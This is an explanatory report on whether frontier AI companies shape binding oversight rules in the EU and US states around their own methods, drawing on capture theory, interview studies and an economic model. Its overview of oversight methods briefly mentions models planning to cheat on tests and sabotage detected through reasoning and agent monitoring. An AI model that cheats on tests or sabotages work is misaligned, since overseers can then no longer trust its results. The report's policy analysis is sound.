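# How frontier AI companies shape mandatory oversight standards around their own practices

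## What a mandated AI oversight standard is and who writes it

A mandated AI oversight standard describes how a developer must test, monitor or document its AI models, and the law either requires developers to follow it or rewards them for doing so. Until 2025, the companies that build the most capable models largely decided for themselves in Europe and the United States how to check their models and how much to publish about the results. The European Union and three American states have since made some of this checking and publishing compulsory, and members of the US Congress have proposed going further.

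The companies developed many of the existing methods, so legislators looking for something to require will often find a company procedure first. Critics of the industry think this gives the firms too much control. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for a law under which "the government, not AI companies" would set binding safety standards. Anthropic, one of the companies, has defended California's law, arguing that making voluntary practices legally binding stops developers from quietly abandoning them when competition intensifies.

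### The companies and their methods

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones. A developer already established at that level is an incumbent, and one still trying to reach it is an entrant. The labs usually use several oversight methods at once to check and correct what their models do.

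In training with human feedback, people read two or more answers from a model and mark the best one. The developer trains a second model to predict those marks, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well. The method is limited by how well people can tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

Few people can judge ten thousand lines of code written by a model. AI-assisted review gives part of that task to another model, which looks for errors or grades the work against written principles, so that a person can check the criticism instead of the whole output. The reviewing model may miss the same things as the model under review, particularly when one company trained both.

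Monitoring means checking what models do as they work. Many current models write out intermediate steps while solving a problem, and people or other models can inspect this reasoning for signs of, say, a plan to cheat on a test. This helps only while the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Developers also monitor agents, which are models that act through software tools, by recording their commands and flagging or blocking suspicious ones.

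Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it, for instance by finding and exploiting security holes or guiding a novice through work on a pathogen. A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* therefore lists what assessors need to disclose: the system they tested, its tools, how they drew out its capabilities, what resources were available and how they checked the results.

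A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically ties levels of capability to safeguards that the lab promises to have ready. Anthropic has had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A system card is a document that a lab publishes when it releases a model, covering the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

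A legislature can require a company to publish a framework without specifying whether the framework relies on human feedback, AI review or something else. It can also prescribe the procedure. Much of the disagreement about whether the law favours the labs' own methods is about whether a given rule prescribes a procedure or only requires a framework.

### Four routes from practice to obligation

The most direct way to mandate a practice is to name it in a statute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do damage on a large scale, to evaluate them. Legislators decide the wording of these laws, and changing it normally takes another vote.

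Statutes tend to be short on detail, and legislators can leave the detail to a technical standard that somebody else writes. In the EU, according to the European Commission, the process starts when the Commission asks the European standards organisations for a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that gives detail to an EU law. Its request for the AI Act covers ten areas, including risk management, record keeping through logs, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the drafting and run a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend as observers and advisers but do not draft. The Commission then compares the finished text with the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The most detailed explanation of what "human oversight" means in practice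 will therefore come from a standards committee.

Under the code-of-practice route, a public authority organises the drafting of commitments and companies choose whether to sign. For the most capable models, Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The EU published its code for general-purpose models in July 2025 and has since added one on marking AI-generated content. The law firm Reed Smith judged that the second code gained considerable weight once the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had formally found it adequate. The Act also lets the Commission give a code "general validity" across the Union, but it is unsettled what that would mean for companies that never signed.

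A voluntary scheme can also become compulsory later. In September 2026 six companies agreed with the White House on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no means of enforcing the pact, which is a stopgap while there is no federal legislation. Deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

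Those internal standards matter because the companies will write them and a later Congress could adopt them. No federal law has adopted such standards yet, but bills already build on present arrangements. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. At state level, company practices have already become law. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the framework it published to comply with SB 53 grew out of practices it had followed for years, and that other labs had voluntarily adopted similar practices.

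### How a voluntary standard binds

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. *Article 40* of the EU AI Act applies this presumption of conformity to high-risk systems (AI used in fields such as employment, education or critical infrastructure) and to general-purpose models. The Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the firm's compliance has to disprove it.

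Suppose a standard on human oversight called for trained staff to review a sample of logged decisions. A developer that did this and kept the paperwork would be fairly safe legally. Another developer could lawfully use automated monitors that catch more errors, but it would have to build its own case that the monitors satisfy the statute, pay for the supporting tests and legal advice, and risk losing the argument. The better method could easily be more expensive to defend. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, concludes that most companies selling AI in the EU will follow the standards because that is the easiest way to obey the law.

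For frontier models, this pressure is mostly still to come. The harmonised standards in preparation concern high-risk systems, and the Commission expected the first of them during 2026. In the meantime, the code of practice puts weaker pressure on providers. Signing is voluntary and creates no presumption of conformity, but a provider of a systemic-risk model that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission has also indicated that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

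### The law in December 2026

Binding rules for frontier models exist in the EU and in three US states. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, and those with systemic-risk models must also assess and mitigate risks and report incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. The US has no federal statute. Three serious bills are before Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

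MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three state laws nearly identical, and reported that OpenAI endorses the laws as the basis of a de facto national standard. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard, which would give the three legislatures influence over much of the American industry.

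### The argument in five premises

The case that frontier labs shape mandatory standards around their own practices, to the detriment of others, breaks down into five claims:

1. Labs gain from rules modelled on methods they already use.
2. Labs have access to the people who write the rules.
3. The rules come to match the labs' practice because of that access.
4. The cost of the rules falls harder on entrants than on incumbents.
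5. The required method then persists, even when a better one exists.

A company gains from a rule that requires what it already does, because it has little to change. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies have internal policies, and the closer a standard comes to them "the easier to comply". But a lab might gain more from a weak rule, or from none. In the same investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory mostly accuses large technology firms of pushing for light, hard-to-enforce standards. Such lobbying is called dilution, and it would make a rule weaker for everyone instead of steering it toward one firm's methods.

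Access is the best documented of the five. OpenAI reports that it sits on the international standards subcommittee for AI and takes part in a consortium led by the US standards agency NIST. It also says it helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria for assessing AI systems. Its stated aim is to turn lessons from frontier development into practices that governments, companies and independent assessors can use. None of this is improper. People who have never tested a frontier model would struggle to write a good standard for testing one, and the Commission defends the industry majority on the European committee partly by arguing that technical standards need industry's input.

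The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which a resemblance between rule and practice cannot establish. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus, visible in bills from several states, on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Lobbying could have produced that consensus, but so could legislators copying one another or sensibly preferring to require something companies had already shown they could do. Access could matter because, as Shrishak describes, drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame." Showing that this happened in a particular case takes evidence about the drafting itself, such as a request from a lab followed by a change in the text. The labs also differ, so a rule that suits one may inconvenience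 another. And some rules go beyond the industry's established practices. Illinois requires independent audits of large frontier developers, a provision that, as MultiState notes, advocates had wanted in the California and New York laws but failed to keep there.

Whether a standard burdens new entrants more than incumbents depends heavily on who is exempt. Anthropic praises SB 53 for sparing smaller companies, and its own proposal for a federal law would cover only established developers of the most capable models. Such an exemption protects most start-ups. It does less for a developer growing toward the threshold, because incumbents had several years to build their testing and documentation and that developer will have to do it quickly.

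How long a standard keeps current oversight methods in place depends on how specific its text is. Anthropic says its federal proposal avoids locking in particular technical approaches, and the American Enterprise Institute favours mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up with. A developer could replace every oversight method it uses and still satisfy a duty to publish a framework. A standard that spelled out how reviewers must sample a model's logs would leave the developer much less room to change its methods. In the EU, standards committees write rules at that level of detail.

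## When industry influence counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A company can therefore help write a rule, and even profit from it, without this counting as capture. OpenAI's seat on an international standards subcommittee gives it access, but anyone alleging capture would also have to show that the company used this access to get a rule that left the public worse off.

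### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes this conclusion and adds Mancur Olson's explanation of why the public resists so little. If a rule is worth $50 million to one company and costs 100 million people a dollar each, the public loses twice what the company gains. But the company can afford lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar.

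In the classic model of regulatory capture, incumbents often want more regulation, such as strict licensing requirements, because it keeps new competitors out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that most commentators on AI use the term in this sense. Researchers have widened it to include rules that an industry has weakened. Someone who accuses a lab of capture may therefore mean that it backed a strict law or that it weakened one.

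Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to AI. Wei and colleagues adapt their test for capture partly from Carpenter's chapter on detecting and measuring it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss. Their test requires both that the policy outcome go against the public interest and that it result from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through an identifiable channel.

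A lab might benefit a good deal if legislative staff found its safety framework online, thought it sensible and copied it into a bill, but this would not be capture because the lab did nothing to bring it about. Lobbying hard for a law that served the public well would not be capture either. Capture does not require bribery or bad faith, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes it as a process that need not be corrupt.

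### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a common alliance behind regulation that he called "bootleggers and Baptists," after two groups that benefited from or supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when legal shops closed. The two groups didn't have to meet, and the Baptists' moral concern was sincere.

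R Street, a think tank that favours private governance of AI, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. Advocates' warnings make it politically easier for lawmakers to pass rules that also suit incumbents, and R Street expects those rules to burden mainly smaller firms and newcomers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that people inside a company may share their concerns, but it thinks the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly.

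The bootleggers' profits don't establish that the public lost. That depends on whether the law did what the Baptists hoped and what the public gave up for it. If a testing requirement stopped the release of a dangerous model, the public could be better off even though an incumbent also made money from it. R Street's argument is also theoretical and cites no AI law whose text such an alliance changed. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, objected that not every safety rule is capture and noted that even challengers to the big companies were asking governments to step in.

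Yandle's theory is more useful as a warning about evidence. When reformers and companies want the same rule, a record of the companies' meetings and letters doesn't show that they influenced lawmakers, who may have passed the rule entirely for the reformers' reasons.

### Four kinds of influence

People use "capture" for several activities that affect a rule differently. One is steering, which moves the rule toward one firm's methods and may leave it just as strict. For example, if a bill requires developers to detect sabotage by their own models, a lab might persuade the drafters to specify monitoring of the models' readable reasoning, which the lab already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into regulation partly to force their competitors up to the same level.

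Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave an example of dilution when they described attempts to raise the computing-power threshold in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. They also described a push for a broad open-source exemption, which is harder to classify because it would have had two effects. It would have diluted the Act, and it would also have helped developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) more than developers who keep their models closed.

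Blocking stops a rule from being made. Interviewees had heard companies tell policymakers that regulating general-purpose AI would make the United States lose an arms race with China. A company that wants its own methods in law needs a law, so blocking and steering are opposite aims at any given moment, but one can follow the other. R Street suggests that some firms get involved because they expect costlier regulation if they stay out, and those firms might well have preferred no rule.

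Companies also supply expertise that the state lacks. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, explains that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more, and that anticipating new risks may require being close to frontier development. It also warns that letting companies alone decide what regulators need to know invites "informational capture". In practice, companies' advice is both useful and self-interested. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that fitted the company's goals.

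### A lab that is sincere and also profits

The staff of the lab that monitors its models' reasoning might honestly believe that this is the best way to catch sabotage, while the lab would also save money and gain an advantage if the law required it. Their honesty has little bearing on whether the lab's lobbying amounts to capture.

If legislators would otherwise have passed nothing, and the requirement catches dangerous behaviour that nobody would have looked for, both the public and the lab gain, and this is not capture. But if legislators were about to require every developer to catch a set share of sabotage attempts in independent tests, by any method it liked, the lab's version rules out cheaper monitors that work equally well. The public then gets no extra safety for the extra cost, which meets both of Wei and colleagues' conditions for capture. The case is harder to classify if the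 lab's method is the best available when legislators vote but a poor one three years later. The harm then depends on how easily the law can change.

Other definitions of capture can lead to different conclusions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes one under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated companies favour. By that definition, a regulator that kept taking the lab's advice would be captured even if the advice were excellent. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) defines capture as the use of power to turn regulations into unjust enrichment, so a lab with the best method could deny capture by arguing that it had earned its profit. Wei and colleagues' test is the most useful here because it depends on how the rule affects the public.

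Even sincere testimony can give lawmakers a one-sided picture. Engineers know their own method best and have seen it succeed, so their honest testimony will tend to favour it. Companies can also skew the mix of witnesses without asking anyone to lie. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry can support people who "genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up" with its own, instead of paying anyone to change their mind.

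A lab's motives could be tested by its reaction to an equivalence clause, which would let developers use any other method that performs as well as the required one. A lab that cared only about safety should have little objection in principle, whereas one that also wanted an advantage over its competitors would lose some of that advantage. The test is imperfect, since a sincere lab might fear that rivals would claim equivalence for weak methods, but such a lab could ask for strict equivalence criteria instead of opposing the clause.

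### Evidence that would settle a case

Telling these situations apart requires evidence about what the rule would have been without the company's influence, who gained from the change, and whether the public lost.

| Influence | The rule without it | Who gains | How the public could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Equally strict, but open to other methods or based on a different one | The firm whose method the rule requires | Higher costs for no extra safety, or a better method shut out |
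| Dilution | Stricter | Most or all regulated firms | Weaker protection |
| Blocking | In force | The firms it would have covered | No new protection |
| Supplying expertise | Vaguer or less workable | Potentially everyone | Selective advice that officials cannot check |

The hardest thing to establish is what the rule would have said without industry influence. Comparing successive drafts can help, but a European policy executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a proposal is drafted may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. If companies exert influence at that stage, researchers have no earlier text to compare. They could instead look at what another jurisdiction wrote with less company involvement, or at what independent experts recommended at the time.

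An official reply to a company is weak evidence that the company changed anything. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the places where agencies cited public comments. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. But other research that Tran and colleagues review finds that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, so the evidence overall does not justify automatic suspicion or trust.

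Showing who gained requires comparing the rule's costs for different developers, including whether it raises rivals' costs more than those of the firm that asked for it. A gain for one lab over the others suggests steering, while relief for the whole industry looks more like dilution or blocking.

Judging whether the public has lost out requires a benchmark, and people disagree about what it should be. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, their interviewees named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but other goals included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. A costly testing rule might succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. Oversight methods can be judged more narrowly, by whether the required method catches fewer serious failures than the alternatives would at a similar cost.

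### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and to people in research, think tanks, advocacy and philanthropy, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. After asking about the goals of regulation and the companies involved, the interviewer showed participants a table of influence mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

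Agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy (such as lobbying and private meetings) came up in 13. Academic capture (influencing researchers who in turn influence policy) came up in 10, and information management (withholding information or releasing it selectively) came up in nine.

The agenda-setting finding is the most relevant to steering. Interviewees worried that companies promote default standards by publishing their own practices, and Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 voluntary commitments as examples. They add that such self-regulation can often be beneficial. But most interviewees were more concerned that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were doubtful. One said developers had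 yet to commercialise their products successfully and so were not trying to build legal barriers against rivals. The other thought such barriers made little difference when a training run already costs a billion dollars.

In early 2024, most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. No general-purpose AI rules were being enforced in the US, the UK or the EU then, so their view is little evidence about the laws in force now. The sample was also small and not random, and the table may have prompted people to mention mechanisms they would not have raised unaided. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, which shows wide concern about it among these experts but not how often it works.

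Birhane and colleagues sorted the mechanisms of capture into 27 types and coded 100 news articles for them, finding 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The researchers drew the other 25 at random from a collection of articles about regulation and capture that they had put together for their own discussions.

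How often capture mechanisms appeared depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection and 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the industry it regulates, appeared in 24% of the collection and 5% of the Reuters stories. Eleven of the Reuters stories contained no capture mechanism.

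The coding also took a lot of interpretation. Two people read each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had no match for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to reach a final list, but their initial disagreement suggests that another pair of readers could arrive at rather different totals.

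Two of the 27 mechanisms concern standard-setting. In one, companies set standards through a consortium without other interested parties; in the other, a dominant company dictates practice. Neither was among the ten most frequent mechanisms, which together made up half of all instances. Steering through standards may be more common than this ranking suggests, because Reuters headlines seldom cover a technical committee's choice of wording. The common mechanisms mostly involved public argument or companies ignoring and stretching existing law. Breaking a copyright law, for example, does not change what the law requires. The most frequent justifications, that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, also fit attempts to weaken or block rules better than an attempt to make one lab's method compulsory.

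Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but write that they do not seek to quantify its extent. Their study counts reports of behaviour, and the study by Wei and colleagues counts experts' concerns. To measure capture, either study would have had to start with a set of rules and establish how many industry had changed at the public's expense.

### Whether AI is especially prone to capture

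Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. The Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper attributes this to the technology's complexity, the high stakes, and the concentration of power in a few large firms. All three reasons are plausible, because complexity makes officials dependent on the companies, fear of a disaster can rush them into accepting whatever solution is available, and a handful of firms can organise more easily than millions of citizens.

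The argument from complexity holds that businesses overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues partly tested it using 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture.

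Frontier labs may still have an information advantage that citation counts in public comments don't capture. The business category covers far more than the labs, and private meetings produce no public comments to count. Citations are also an imperfect measure of expertise, since a lab could cite nothing while describing unpublished test results that outsiders can't check.

Concentration also gives the labs less of an advantage than Olson's theory would suggest, because they face organised opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens, and predicts that some of them will try to sway an AI regulator in their own favour. Their lobbying could limit the labs' influence on copyright or jobs. They have less reason to lobby a committee that is deciding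 how developers should sample a model's logs, so the labs may meet little resistance on the details of oversight methods.

The best reply to Metcalf is that a government cannot avoid capture simply by declining to regulate, because capture includes weak and missing rules. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought weak rules or none were the more likely result of industry influence, and a legislature that held back for fear of capture could produce that result without any lobbying.

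## Whether rules modelled on a lab's own methods cost new developers more

A lab that persuades legislators to require its own oversight method gains an edge over competitors only if the requirement costs competitors more than it costs the lab. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrasted it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing loses money immediately in exchange for an uncertain reward. A firm that makes its competitors' products more expensive to produce can profit even if they all stay in business, because they cut back and it can raise its price or take some of their customers at once.

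Salop and Scheffman listed government regulation among the ways a firm can raise its rivals' costs. They wrote that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator". A rule can have this effect even when it treats every firm identically. In one case they cite, an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small firms, which depended heavily on labour, than for the dominant firms, which had invested more in capital.

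In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant firm faces many small ones. The dominant firm gains if a rule raises the price it can get for its current output by more than it raises its own average cost. The price rises further when the rule adds a lot to the small firms' costs and when customers have little choice but to keep buying. Customers normally lose because they pay more. Salop and Scheffman allow for an exception when the rule also makes people want the product more, and a safety standard might do that. If hospitals bought AI models only once a standard ensured testing for serious failures, they could be better off despite a higher price.

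### Costs the incumbent has already paid

A lab that already monitors its models' readable reasoning has paid for the software, the staff and the examples of suspicious behaviour used to test the monitors. If a legislature then makes such monitoring compulsory, the lab's additional cost is mainly the paperwork that proves it complies. A competitor that relies on another method has to build the whole system, and if its models don't write out their reasoning readably, it may have to change the models too.

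Part of the lab's spending recurs, though. Monitors use computing power every time they read a transcript, and each new model needs new tests. A legal duty would also prevent a lab that now monitors voluntarily from stopping when money is tight. A developer that starts in 2027 can avoid some of its predecessors' costly mistakes by reading their safety frameworks and system cards and hiring some of the people who wrote them.

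### A worked example with two labs

Imagine an incumbent and an entrant that sell the same AI service. The price is 100 minus the total amount they sell, and each unit costs either firm 40 to supply. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other sells. A firm with unit cost c that expects its competitor to sell q units does best by selling (100 − c − q)/2. Solving the two firms' equations together gives each an output of

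(100 − 2 × its own unit cost + the other firm's unit cost) / 3

and a profit equal to the square of that output. With costs of 40 each, both sell 20 units at a price of 60 and earn 400.

A new rule requires the incumbent's oversight method. It adds 3 to the incumbent's unit cost and 12 to the entrant's, because the entrant has to adopt an unfamiliar procedure. The incumbent sells 22 units and earns 484, while the entrant sells 13 and earns 169. The price rises by 5, more than the incumbent's extra unit cost of 3.

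The incumbent gains only if the rule raises the entrant's unit cost by more than twice as much as it raises the incumbent's. This is because the incumbent's output changes by a third of the difference between the entrant's cost increase and twice its own. If the rule added 3 to the incumbent's unit cost and 5 to the entrant's, the incumbent's profit would fall to about 387. The same condition holds when several identical incumbents face a single entrant, though each incumbent gains less.

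These are variable costs, which grow with sales, as the cost of monitoring does when customers use a model more. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that theorists had traditionally concentrated on variable costs. But much of the cost of overseeing a frontier model is fixed. Writing a safety framework or testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose the rule also demands fixed spending of 180, which the incumbent made years ago. The entrant would earn 169 but have to spend 180, so it would do better to leave, and the incumbent would have the market to itself and earn about 812. The fixed cost alone would not have driven the entrant out, since a firm earning 400 could pay 180 and stay.

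Exempting the entrant reverses the result. Its unit cost remains 40 while the incumbent's is 43, and it earns 441 against the incumbent's 324.

| Situation | Price | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Rule adds 3 to the incumbent's unit cost and 12 to the entrant's | 65 | 484 | 169 |
| Same rule, plus a fixed cost of 180 that the incumbent has already paid | 71.5 | 812 | 0 (leaves) |
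| Rule adds 3 to the incumbent's unit cost and exempts the entrant | 61 | 324 | 441 |

The numbers are invented and leave out any benefit from the rule, such as preventing a disaster. They can still help interpret a lab's lobbying. An incumbent that cared only about profit would like the unequal rule best and would prefer no rule to one that exempted the entrant, so it would fight exemptions for small developers.

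### Who the size thresholds exempt

The American state laws resemble the last row of the table more than the second. Under California's SB 53, anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model is a frontier developer, but most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller ones mainly have to report serious incidents and publish a short document for each model, listing details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) presents the two tiers as a way to put stricter obligations on developers with more resources.

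| Rule or proposal | Computing power used in training | Test of company size | Developers below the size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Short report on each model, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Short report on each model, incident reports |
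| Illinois | Definition nearly identical to California's | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Lighter duties |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | None in the presumption | No lower tier based on revenue |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research and development above $1 billion a year | Not covered |

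California's legislators widened the exemption as the bill advanced. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an amendment added a revenue test of $100 million to the existing computing test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised the figure to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee lists both changes among those that answered opponents' concerns. Most of the groups it names as opposing the bill or seeking amendments are trade associations, including TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. In this case industry pressure reduced the burden on younger labs, the opposite of what the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict.

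New York made a similar change. Its original law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. This helps a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold little. The amended law also no longer covers a model merely because its developer made it by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them fall outside the definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*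 (2026).

New developers get less protection in the EU. The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. A start-up with no revenue could therefore face the same category of obligations as Google. The unequal rule in the worked example is a better guide to the risk for new developers in the EU than in California, particularly once detailed European standards for frontier models exist.

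In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law with the EU's computing threshold and a test of company size. A developer would meet the size test if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending criterion would cover a well-funded new lab with no revenue, which the state laws excuse from their heavier duties. That would benefit an incumbent if the lab became a serious competitor. The criterion also has a good safety reason, because a model can be dangerous whether or not anyone has bought it.

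The same reasoning counts against exemptions in general. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might become equally or more dangerous. A legislature that exempts new developers to protect them accepts some of that risk.

In Congress, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft released in June 2026, likewise places its heaviest duty on large developers. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that they would undergo audits twice a year and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. By contrast, California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation and New York at $3 million for repeat violations. The same maximum fine is a greater threat to a company with $600 million in revenue than to one with $60 billion.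 Anthropic's proposal would avoid this by scaling penalties with global revenue.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small competitors, since they are exempt from most of the law's requirements. But companies above the $500 million threshold must meet the full requirements, including a rich company that has only recently begun to build frontier models and an established one that oversees its models differently. An incumbent could still gain an advantage over either if the law required the incumbent's own method.

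### Labs that outgrow their exemption

A new developer may cross the computing threshold without setting out to build an unusually powerful model. Orrick notes in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper and better hardware could bring more developers under the law over time. California therefore has its Department of Technology review the definitions every year, starting in 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The calculation also includes fine-tuning and other work done after the initial training, so Cooley warns that later changes could push a model over the threshold.

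Low revenue may protect young labs less than it seems to, because the laws also count money earned by affiliates. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. Several labs have had very large investors. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, listed Microsoft and Nvidia as backers of Inflection AI, and Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce as backers of Cohere. If these investors' revenue counted, a lab could be "large" from its first day. The Illinois law makes this less likely for minority investors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate as a person who controls the company, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, so an investor with a tenth of the shares and no control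 would not usually qualify.

A lab that grows past $500 million in revenue on its own takes on several new duties at once. If its revenue rises from $300 million one year to $600 million the next, it becomes a large developer the following January and must publish a safety framework, have procedures to carry it out and send the state regular risk summaries. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York adds a fee to cover the regulator's running costs. If the state divided it equally among large developers, the newest would probably pay the largest percentage of its revenue.

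In the worked example, a firm's profit would drop from 441 to 169 if it lost its exemption, so it might deliberately stay small. That is hard to imagine at a $500 million threshold unless compliance was extremely expensive, because a lab would have to turn away paying customers to avoid writing documents and running tests. Timing is a more realistic problem, because a growing lab would need the same safety specialists for the legal work and for its next model, and might have to delay one of them. Giving newly large developers a year to comply would remove much of this disadvantage.

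### Developers who release their model's weights

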